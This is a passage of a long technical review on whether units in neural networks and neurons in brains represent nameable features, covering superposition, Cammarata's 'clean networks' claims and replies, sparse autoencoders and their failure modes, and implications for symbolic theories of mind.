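| B | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| C | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| D | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| E | 0.309 | −0.951 |

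To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1. The checks for its neighbours B and E each give 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, and those for C and D give −0.809. The later layer can remove this interference by adding a bias of −0.309 to every result and replacing anything negative with zero. That leaves 0.691 for A and 0 for the other four, so two units have stored five features without confusion.

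The scheme can fail when two features occur together. If A and C are both present, the activations add up to 0.191 and 0.588. The check for B then gives 0.618, or 0.309 after the bias, while A and C both end up at zero. The later layer therefore detects only B, the one feature between them, even though B is absent. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more will occur together in only about one in a thousand inputs, and the network may gain more from the extra features than it loses through errors. If each is present half the time, two or more will occur together in 81% of inputs.

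Neither unit has a simple name. Unit 1 responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two, and unit 2 responds to four. Someone who looked only at the strongest positive inputs for unit 1 would name it after A. The grouping is also arbitrary, because the pentagon works equally well whichever features are neighbours.

But units can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways that such units can arise. In the simplest, the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the units' axes. For example, feature A could set two units to 0.7 and 0.7, and feature B could set them to 0.7 and −0.7. Both units respond to both features, yet there are as many units as features and no interference. The second way involves features that a network represents nonlinearly, and the third involves representations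 built by composition that have no separate features.

### The case against superposition in InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that he and his co-authors had misread their evidence. He presents this as a working hypothesis. By "clean" he means that the things a unit responds to belong together for reasons people can follow, even if the unit does more than one thing. He therefore thinks researchers can study units directly without first untangling them.

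The cat-and-car unit is one of his two main reinterpretations. Earlier researchers had looked mostly at the inputs that activated it most. Cammarata's group also looked at the inputs that pushed its activation furthest below zero, and changed how they made synthetic images so that the images activated the network more like real photographs do. Gao reports that the unit responds to V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, and the spray from a fireboat, and that round things such as balls and wheels drive its activation negative.

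"V shape" is a better name than "cat or car" because it also covers things that are neither cats nor cars. But the researchers chose the name by looking at examples, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. If the name is right, the unit should respond to a folded sheet of paper held so that it forms a V, and much less to a cat curled up in a ball.

His other reinterpretation concerns the circuit that "Zoom In" used to introduce superposition. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog units in the next, and Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those units for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that nothing reads that combination, and that he never saw another such circuit. According to Gao, the supposed dog units detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The synthetic images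 for these units showed dogs because the training photographs contained many more dogs than cars.

Cammarata attributes the remaining hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. When he made ordinary architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one unit for all cars, while a larger one had separate units for many specific cars.

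This result is easier to accept for the last layer than it would be for the middle of the network. The last layer feeds almost directly into the categories the network learned to name, so its units can be expected to correspond to those categories or to parts of them. The 99 to 100% also counts units with a reasonably clear explanation, a much looser standard than Gale and colleagues used. They predicted that local codes would be very unlikely so close to an output with one unit per category. The result and the prediction could both be right, because a unit can be easy to describe and still respond to some things outside its description.

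Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a shortage of units causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Gao reports that each was instead interpretable, but broader than the units in the original layer. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

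This counts against the idea that a network combines unrelated features in the same units whenever it has too few units. But superposition works best for features that seldom occur together, and curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, so an early visual layer may gain little from it. Similarly limiting the number of units in a layer that handles rare objects would be a stronger test.

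*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same model. These are secondary networks that re-express unit activity as a longer list of features. The autoencoders split some polysemantic units into parts with more consistent meanings, and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any single unit. In AlexNet, an older image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, which are weighted combinations of units, gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from single units.

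### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition for explaining why a unit responds to apparently unrelated things. In this account, a unit picks up new inputs during training that are related to ones it already detects. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last inputs look unrelated because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

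Gao gives a longer chain, in which a unit's responses extend from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would probably call the unit polysemantic.

Almost any two things can be joined by a chain of associations, so a plausible story told afterwards is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from following a unit through training and seeing it acquire the links in the order of the chain, which Cammarata says he has now done for many units. Researchers could go further by predicting which inputs a unit will start responding to next.

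The explanation also doesn't make every such unit nameable. A person can understand how "iy" led to "do it yourself" and still have no short phrase that predicts when the unit will fire. By the standard used here for neurons, the unit would have several names instead of one.

### Units in large language models

Cammarata extends the argument to language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of unit poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

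These are percentages of poles, not of whole units. If a unit responds positively to V shapes and negatively to round ones, both of its poles could pass this test, but the unit would still need two names. Franke and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex, where many neurons had one feature that excited them and another that suppressed them.

The count also depends on whether one includes weak activations. Cammarata writes that a unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and that a unit for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and associates. He says that including weak activations tends to add related things more than arbitrary ones. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He warns against relying on any single score, but included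 one partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the units of a small one-layer language model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. The OpenAI project of the same year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% doesn't measure how much clearer units have become, because the models, the tools and the scoring all changed.

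In November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of units. For each token, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%.

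That makes a label based on strong activations less misleading than the shipwreck example suggests, because these units make most of their contribution when they are strongly active. Still, the 2.9% rise in loss isn't trivial. Under a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which loss falls with about the 0.05 power of training computation, it roughly corresponds to training with a little over half the computation.

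Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier units drove each unit and which later ones used its output, and grouped activations with similar roles into "modes". Most units had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some units are polysemantic.

Researchers also tested written descriptions of units in three ways. In the first test, a judge model given a unit's description could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. In the second, they removed the unit and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the third, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

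The 95% means less for units that fire rarely. Suppose a unit is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the unit and wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct. The 73% is more convincing because it measures whether a description predicts activity in enough detail for the rest of the network to use.

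Research outside Goodfire points in a similar direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that tracing a language model's computations takes about as few MLP units as sparse-autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually meant altering many units, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact.

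Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how these results could fit with superposition elsewhere in the same model. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not in the MLP units. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

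### Replies to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several reactions to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of units matter was still an open question.

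Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, since they measure different things. Someone could name every unit without being able to explain what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on how many units act together. The study took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many units 23 models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, or "dense", models.

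The study also examined Goodfire's choice of model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one group of units that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that group, the model kept about 18% of its active units under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. These findings mean that a complete account of one token in a large model would involve a great many named parts. They don't show that the units lack names, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% claim.

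In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and wants the descriptions tested on nonsense, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail on these, just as models of face cells fitted to pictures of objects failed on faces.

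*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained connections. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. The share of units judged interpretable is most informative when researchers have also run the same procedure on an untrained network.

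Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### A search for grandmother cells in medical tables

It is easier to tell what a network represents when its inputs come with labels. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital records from emergency departments and had it predict outcomes such as a transfer to intensive care. They used standard diagnostic codes as the concepts to look for, and compared every code with each of 2,304 units.

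For each pair, they calculated how much a unit's activation revealed about whether a patient had the diagnosis. They then ranked the units:

surprisal = −log(share of units that reveal at least as much about the diagnosis)

selectivity = (surprisal for this diagnosis) / (sum of the unit's surprisals for all diagnoses)

A unit that stood out for one diagnosis and no other would have a selectivity close to 1. Most units were neither salient (high in surprisal) nor selective. A unit in the last layer had the best combination of the two scores, with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations when the model was predicting transfers to intensive care. A unit for transport accidents reached 0.62 in another task. In the other two of the four tasks, even the best pair was not statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective units but no grandmother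 cells.

High surprisal means little without high selectivity. Surprisal is based on a ranking, so some unit must come first for every diagnosis and get the maximum score, even if it reveals almost nothing about that diagnosis. Selectivity depends on the list of concepts and tends to be higher when the list is short. The study also looked only for diagnoses. A unit that responded to "old and short of breath" could be nameable and still score poorly on every diagnosis, much as a V1 cell can fail a test that leaves out its preferred stimulus.

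### How the evidence compares with that for brains

The percentages for networks and brains come from tests that differ too much for a direct comparison.

| What researchers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in small networks (Gale and colleagues) | activations for one category never overlap with those for the rest | usually 0–10% |
| Units in a language model (OpenAI, 2023) | interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
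| Last layer of the improved InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | easy to interpret | 99–100% |
| Unit poles in Qwen3-32B (Cammarata) | one main job, often with offshoots | about 90% |
| Neurons in mouse visual cortex (Allen Brain Observatory) | reliable responses to all four kinds of stimulus | about 10% |
| Human medial temporal lobe cells (Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005) | consistent responses to one person or thing across pictures | about 5% |

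Nobody has applied the 90% standard to a brain. Doing so would require finding each neuron's strongest responses across a vast range of inputs, and researchers can seldom show a patient more than a few hundred pictures. When a neuron seems unresponsive, the reason may often be that it was tested on too few inputs. This is rarely the reason in a network, where researchers can search billions of tokens for whatever a unit responds to.

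Researchers in both fields have found that better tools make neurons easier to interpret. Synthesized images revealed definite preferences in mouse neurons that had seemed unimpressive, and improved images and negative poles did the same for neurons in InceptionV1. Some unnamed neurons may therefore stand for nameable things that nobody has identified. But much of the improvement in InceptionV1 came from changing the network itself. If interpretability depends that much on architecture, results from one kind of network are a poor guide to other kinds, and an even poorer guide to brains.

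He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare methods from neuroscience and AI, and note that researchers in both fields have found the activity profiles of single elements insufficient to explain how a system computes. The fields differ more in the follow-up experiments they allow, because an experimenter can remove any unit in an artificial network, or only its weak activations, and measure the effect on everything the network does.

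Yan and Hayden studied human hippocampal neurons that respond to speech and found that most were polysemantic. They judged the neurons by their preferences across thousands of words, including weak responses. Many units in a language model might also look polysemantic by that measure, since even the *Titanic* unit responds weakly to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues showed that a model works nearly as well without most of its weak activations. Nobody can yet silence only the weak responses in a patient's hippocampus, so it is unknown whether the brain relies on them more than the model does.

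## Extracting nameable features from combinations of units

A group of units can represent a nameable feature even if no single unit in the group does. Researchers look for such features along directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of units. Summing the units' activations with those weights measures how strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of a gender direction in a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives the direction, although no single number in the lists has to track gender.

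### The same activity on two sets of axes

Suppose two units respond to text about food and text about sport. We can describe their activity using one axis for each unit, or using two new axes, P = (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and Q = (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2, which are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food only | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10 | 0 |
| sport only | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 10 |
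| both | 0 | 14.1 | 10 | 10 |

The rotation doesn't change the distances between the three points, and a linear readout works equally well with either description. But P has an obvious name, "food", while unit 2 responds to both subjects. Rotating the axes can just as easily turn a pair of nameable units into a pair of mixtures.

A researcher who doesn't know the names in advance needs another reason to prefer P and Q. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that few axes are active at a time. *Sparse component analysis* (2026), an explanation of a method for brain recordings, compares the sums of absolute values before and after a rotation like this one. For text about food alone, the sum is 10 on P and Q and 14.1 on the units. For text about both subjects, it is 20 on P and Q but still 14.1 on the units. The average sum is therefore lower on P and Q only if fewer than about 41% of the texts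 that involve either subject involve both. If food and sport always occurred together, no method that only reconstructs the activity could separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

### Whether single units are a special set of axes

A set of axes is called a basis. In some parts of a network, the basis given by the units has no special role. Rotating all the activations and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

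This fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. For "sport only", it changes the two units' values from (−7.1, 7.1) to (0, 7.1), which is 5 on both P and Q. If it were applied to P and Q instead, it would leave (0, 10) unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee it.

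The same reasoning should apply to brains, because each neuron has its own spike threshold and can't fire at a negative rate. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape single neurons' tuning so closely that the tuning reveals which algorithm the brain uses.

Researchers can test whether the axes defined by individual units are special by comparing two systems. If only the distances between activity patterns matter, units in one network should match units in another no better than randomly rotated axes do. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that units matched better than chance across image networks that differed in design and training data. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to recordings from several brain systems,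 and found consistent axes between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. This is good evidence that tuning in sensory areas isn't arbitrary, because two brains could have held the same information along quite different axes.

The evidence from language models is weaker. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, gave 627 sentences to 12 models and recorded the numbers in the residual stream. They matched each number in one model to its best counterpart in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, but the difference is tiny: squaring the correlations gives roughly 7% of variance explained instead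 of 6%.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation, and it matched other models and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness far better than the original axes did. They call the original axes "partially canonical". In a separate test on smaller models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it seems to be learned. They note that the original axes in vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation.

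They also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Rotating a model's axes lowered the average correlation with single points in the scans from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. This result is evidence about the model's axes more than the brain's, because they rotated only the model and each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons.

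These results fit Linsefors's expectation of superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP units. They also don't show that any axis has one meaning, since an axis can match its counterpart in another model when both respond to the same odd mixture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder searches for useful directions without labels. It takes a list of activations x and converts it into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, from which it tries to rebuild x. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, which in slightly different notation is

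f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line is the encoder. The second is the decoder, whose output x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature strength, scaled by λ. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower the loss over millions of examples.

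For example, suppose x comes from the earlier pentagon, which stored features A to E in two units. Let the columns of D be the pentagon's five directions, each row of W be 1.447 times the matching direction, every entry of b be −0.447, and c be zero. When A is present, x is (1, 0). The encoder gives A a strength of 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. It gives B and E 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and ReLU sets the negative results for C and D to zero. The decoder then returns (1, 0).

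The penalty is needed because other codes rebuild x just as well. Features B and E, each at a strength of 1.618, also add up to (1, 0). With λ at 0.1, the loss for that code is 0.32, compared with 0.1 for A alone, so training favours the correct code.

The same preference can also favour a wrong answer. When A and C occur together, x is the same as for B alone at a strength of 0.618, which is why the pair registered as B in the earlier check. The true code, with A and C both at 1, has a loss of 0.2, compared with 0.06 for B alone. The encoder above gives B a strength of 0.447 even though B is absent, and its reconstruction error is only about 8% of the squared length of x. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that better reconstruction and sparsity do not establish that a dictionary contains the features that produced the data.

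The penalty also shrinks every feature slightly, because weakening a feature a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. Many recent versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

### From small demonstrations to millions of features

Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in the 1990s as a possible account of V1. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham used sparse autoencoders to find features in small language models. Anthropic scaled the method up to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, in work later posted as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million ever became active.

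These dictionaries left a good deal of activity unexplained. Anthropic reported that its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 the same year. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The part of a network's activity that an autoencoder fails to explain may matter more than its size suggests. *Representation Biases* describes evidence that networks represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons such as simplicity, so the amount of variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance. An autoencoder trained to reduce squared error will tend to miss features that are weak in the activity, even if the network relies on them.

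### Features that split, disappear or change between runs

A larger dictionary may split features from a smaller one as well as add new ones. For example, one feature for birds may become separate features for penguins, owls and so on. This can be useful, since both the broad and narrow features have names, but it makes it unclear how many features the network has.

A more troublesome effect is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for birds and another for penguins. A sentence about penguins should activate both, but the penalty is lower if the penguin feature's direction also includes what birds have in common. The bird feature then does not activate for penguins, so the name "birds" is inaccurate, and a list of the feature's strongest examples would not reveal the error. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, absorption gets worse with larger dictionaries in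 a standard set of tests, except in a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

Repeating the training can also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up the activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

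In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features change between runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction within about 45 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the 30%, but the two figures are compatible because the studies used different models and matching rules, and these dictionaries were an eighth of the size.

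Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones barely worsened the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. As a group, the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of activity space in each run. This resembles the food and sport example, where the plane stays the same but the axes may differ between runs. Some concepts may have no natural axes. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle in a language model's activity, and Goodfire points out that a group of features can capture the whole of such a curved shape, but no individual feature can.

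### How good the names are

Recent studies usually score descriptions of features, much as OpenAI's 2023 project did for units, instead of reporting what share of features have names. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones got a perfect score. Fragments of words came up in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

But a good description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on different amounts of activity and compared them with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Description scores did not rise consistently with more data, and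 in several settings they were higher with less.

A good description also does not show that the network learned the feature. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that even autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features with plausible descriptions. This can happen because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity. A feature that fires for "penguin" may be accurately named and carry information about the text without reflecting anything the model learned in training.

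Autoencoders have also disappointed many researchers in comparisons with linear probes, which are linear readouts trained on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels, and found that the features gave no consistent advantage. However, a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label, so these results count more against using autoencoders to detect known concepts than against using them to look for unexpected ones.

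### Do interventions answer the objection?

All this supports the objection that sparse autoencoders impose nameable parts on activity that may not have any. They model activity as a sum of a few directions, and they return a dictionary of directions even if the activity lacks that structure, much as k-means returns clusters even if the data have none.

Defenders reply that changing a feature often changes the model's output in the way one would expect from the feature's name. In the best-known case, Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is hard to explain if the name is only an interpretation of the examples that activate the feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work on vision models in which researchers call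 for both strongly activating examples and controlled interventions of this kind before accepting a name.

Increasing a feature tenfold takes the model far outside its usual range and shows little about how the model uses that feature in ordinary text. Other tests check for side effects. For example, researchers remove the features associated with one class of text and check whether the model's representation of that class gets worse while its representations of other classes stay intact.

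Ghosh and colleagues ran this test, and dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as the 500-million-token references. Hardly any of the features in the Gemma dictionaries closely matched, so quite different sets of features can pass the same test. Simpler methods also pass similar tests. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that autoencoder features were not competitive with other methods of steering a model's output, including plain written instructions.

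Interventions are good evidence that a direction affects the output as its name suggests. They are much weaker evidence that the dictionary has found the parts the model uses, because nearby directions could have the same effect.

### Decomposing recordings from real neurons

Few researchers have applied these methods to recordings of single neurons, and several of the studies that sound most relevant decompose something else. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) decomposed the internal activity of a transformer trained to predict what mice were seeing from the Allen Brain Observatory's calcium recordings. They expanded 64 numbers inside the transformer into 192 features and kept the 20 strongest for each sample. Reconstructing the 64 numbers from those features explained 88.5% of the variance. When the transformer used the reconstruction in place of the original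 numbers, its accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes fell from about 45% to a little over 40%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The features were more selective than the original numbers. The typical original number was active for 90% of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, and the typical feature for 40%. That is still 16 combinations, far too many for a description as specific as "vertical stripes, moving slowly". Removing features associated with one type of inhibitory neuron reduced accuracy at recognising recordings from that type from 73% to 56%, but did not significantly change accuracy for another type. Some features still mixed the two types. The features come from a model trained on recordings of neurons, and the mouse's brain may not contain them.

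Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) use autoencoder features from language models to predict and interpret activity in human language cortex. Features that predict a brain region's activity well would give that region a readable description, but they come from the language model rather than the brain.

Other methods work on the neural signals directly. Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, recorded from dopamine-carrying fibres in the striatum while a mouse explored objects in a box. Their autoencoder describes the signal as a few brief response shapes that occur at particular moments. The ventral striatum needed only one shape, while the dorsal striatum needed two. This fits their hypothesis that the ventral fibres carry only information about value, while the dorsal fibres mix it with signals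 such as movement or threat. However, the method does not identify what each shape represents, and each optical recording pools many fibres.

*Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* applied the same method to single neurons in mice that smelled pulses of odour. It fitted one response shape to each neuron and supplied the pulse times in advance, so it measured responses to known pulses rather than searching for unknown features. In *NLDisco*, Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina offer a more general tool for finding features in neural recordings. They validated it on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer and the tool recovered it.

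Sparse component analysis is a related method that keeps the number of axes small and looks for a rotation in which few are active at once. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applies it to test whether the motor cortex uses separate groups of signals for separate parts of a skill. In an earlier step of that analysis, which relied on the researchers' guesses about the parts, a slow wave reused the patterns for slow rises and falls, while a wave of changing frequency reused those for faster waves. "Slow rise" is a nameable feature of the population's activity, whether or not any single neuron represents it.

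Too little data may be the main obstacle to doing more. Yan and Hayden's patients heard 7,346 words, nearly 700 times fewer than the 5 million tokens that Ghosh and colleagues used to get a 2% match. A dictionary for 500 neurons could be much smaller than one for a language model, but it would have to work despite noise and all the neurons the electrodes missed. In mice, researchers can record for longer and test the result. They could find a direction across hundreds of neurons, name it using half of the data, and then use patterned light to activate the neurons in the proportions given by that direction. If the mouse behaved as expected from the name, and did not when the same amount of stimulation followed a random direction, that would be far stronger evidence for a nameable feature in a real population than any reconstruction score.

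## What the evidence implies for symbols in brains and networks

Some scientists and philosophers think the brain works partly by manipulating symbols. A symbol in this sense is a discrete, reusable internal item that stands for something and can combine with other symbols by rules that depend on structure. A mind with symbols for Ann, Bo and thanking could use the same three items to think that Ann thanked Bo or that Bo thanked Ann.

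The finding that most neurons do not stand for nameable things seems to count against this view. People often leave the reasoning implicit, but it needs two premises:

1. If the brain computed with symbols, they would appear as neurons with fixed, nameable meanings.
2. Most neurons have no such meaning.

The conclusion is that the brain does not compute with symbols.

### Problems with both premises

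The second premise is fairly well supported for the neurons and stimuli that researchers have tested, but the word "most" weakens the argument, because a brain could keep its symbols in a small minority of its cells. A person with 30,000 concepts and 1,000 dedicated neurons for each, all in the medial temporal lobe, would need 30 million neurons, about 3% of the billion or so cells there. Pictures of 100 of those concepts would activate only 100,000 dedicated neurons, or one in 10,000 of the region's cells, so a researcher who recorded from 1,000 random cells would probably find none of them. Real recordings turn up selective cells far more often, so the medial temporal lobe evidently does not work like this, but the example shows that a brain could have symbols even if most of its neurons do not stand for nameable things.

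A bigger problem with the first premise is that it fails even for ordinary computers. A computer typically stores the capital letter A as the eight bits 01000001. The last bit is also on for C, E and the digit 1, and no single bit means A. An engineer who recorded the bits one at a time would fail to find an everyday phrase for most of them. The computer still has a symbol for A, because its circuits copy, compare and move the eight bits as a group.

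The argument therefore works only against the theory that each symbol has its own neuron. Some researchers defend that theory.

### The localist reply

Jeffrey Bowers disputes the second premise, arguing, as described earlier, that a cell can stand for one thing even if it also responds to others. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes Bowers's key claim that a neuron "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else.

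*Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* argues that the main evidence against such cells is irrelevant because it comes from failures to find neurons selective for unfamiliar stimuli, while the theory is about how the brain identifies familiar ones. This is a fair complaint about experiments in which animals see photographs of things they have never encountered. It is less convincing for the human recordings, in which patients saw famous people and some cells still responded to several of them.

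Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, attributes two core claims to the connectionist tradition in psychology: that all knowledge is distributed, and that thinking does not involve symbols. Bowers argues that deep networks challenge both, because they learn units selective for meaningful categories and need symbolic additions for some tasks. The two claims are separable, though, since a network could have nameable units without symbols, or the reverse.

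Roy (2017) goes further than Bowers, arguing in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* that neurons with a meaning of their own are symbols in the computing sense, because each resembles a piece of memory assigned to a variable. Part of the evidence is that neurons in some areas form columns, narrow vertical groups with similar preferences. Roy interprets the columns as a search mechanism that compares an input with many stored features at once.

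Columns are weak evidence for symbols of whole objects. Roy's own review quotes the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka, who found columns for complex shapes in the inferior temporal cortex, as saying that most cells there represent features of objects, so it takes a combination of cells to represent an object. The comparison with variables is also flawed, because a neuron that always stands for Ann is more like a constant, while a variable in a program can hold Ann now and Bo a moment later.

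Roy also claims that there is no evidence for distributed representation in the brain. Roy argues that some of its proponents said only dense codes, in which many neurons are active, can support generalisation, and that nobody has found any. But Roy's own definition of a distributed code, which matches the one given earlier, does not require many neurons to be active.

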